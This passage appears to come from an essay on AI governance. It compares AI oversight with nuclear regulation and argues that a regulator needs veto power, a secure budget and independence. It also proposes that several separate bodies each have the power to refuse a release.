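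Governments also face production pressures, as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Soviet owners of Chernobyl did. A government that wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival may press developers to move faster. An overseer of AI therefore needs the same protections as a nuclear regulator: the power to say no, a secure budget and secure jobs for its leaders. The White House accord provides none of these, and President Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

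Several bodies with separate powers to refuse a release would be harder to pressure than one. A developer might need the consent of both its own safety committee and a regulator, so that a president could not silence the committee and investors could not silence the regulator. But this would be a weak safeguard if both relied on test results supplied by the developer, because one misleading report could lead both to approve the release.
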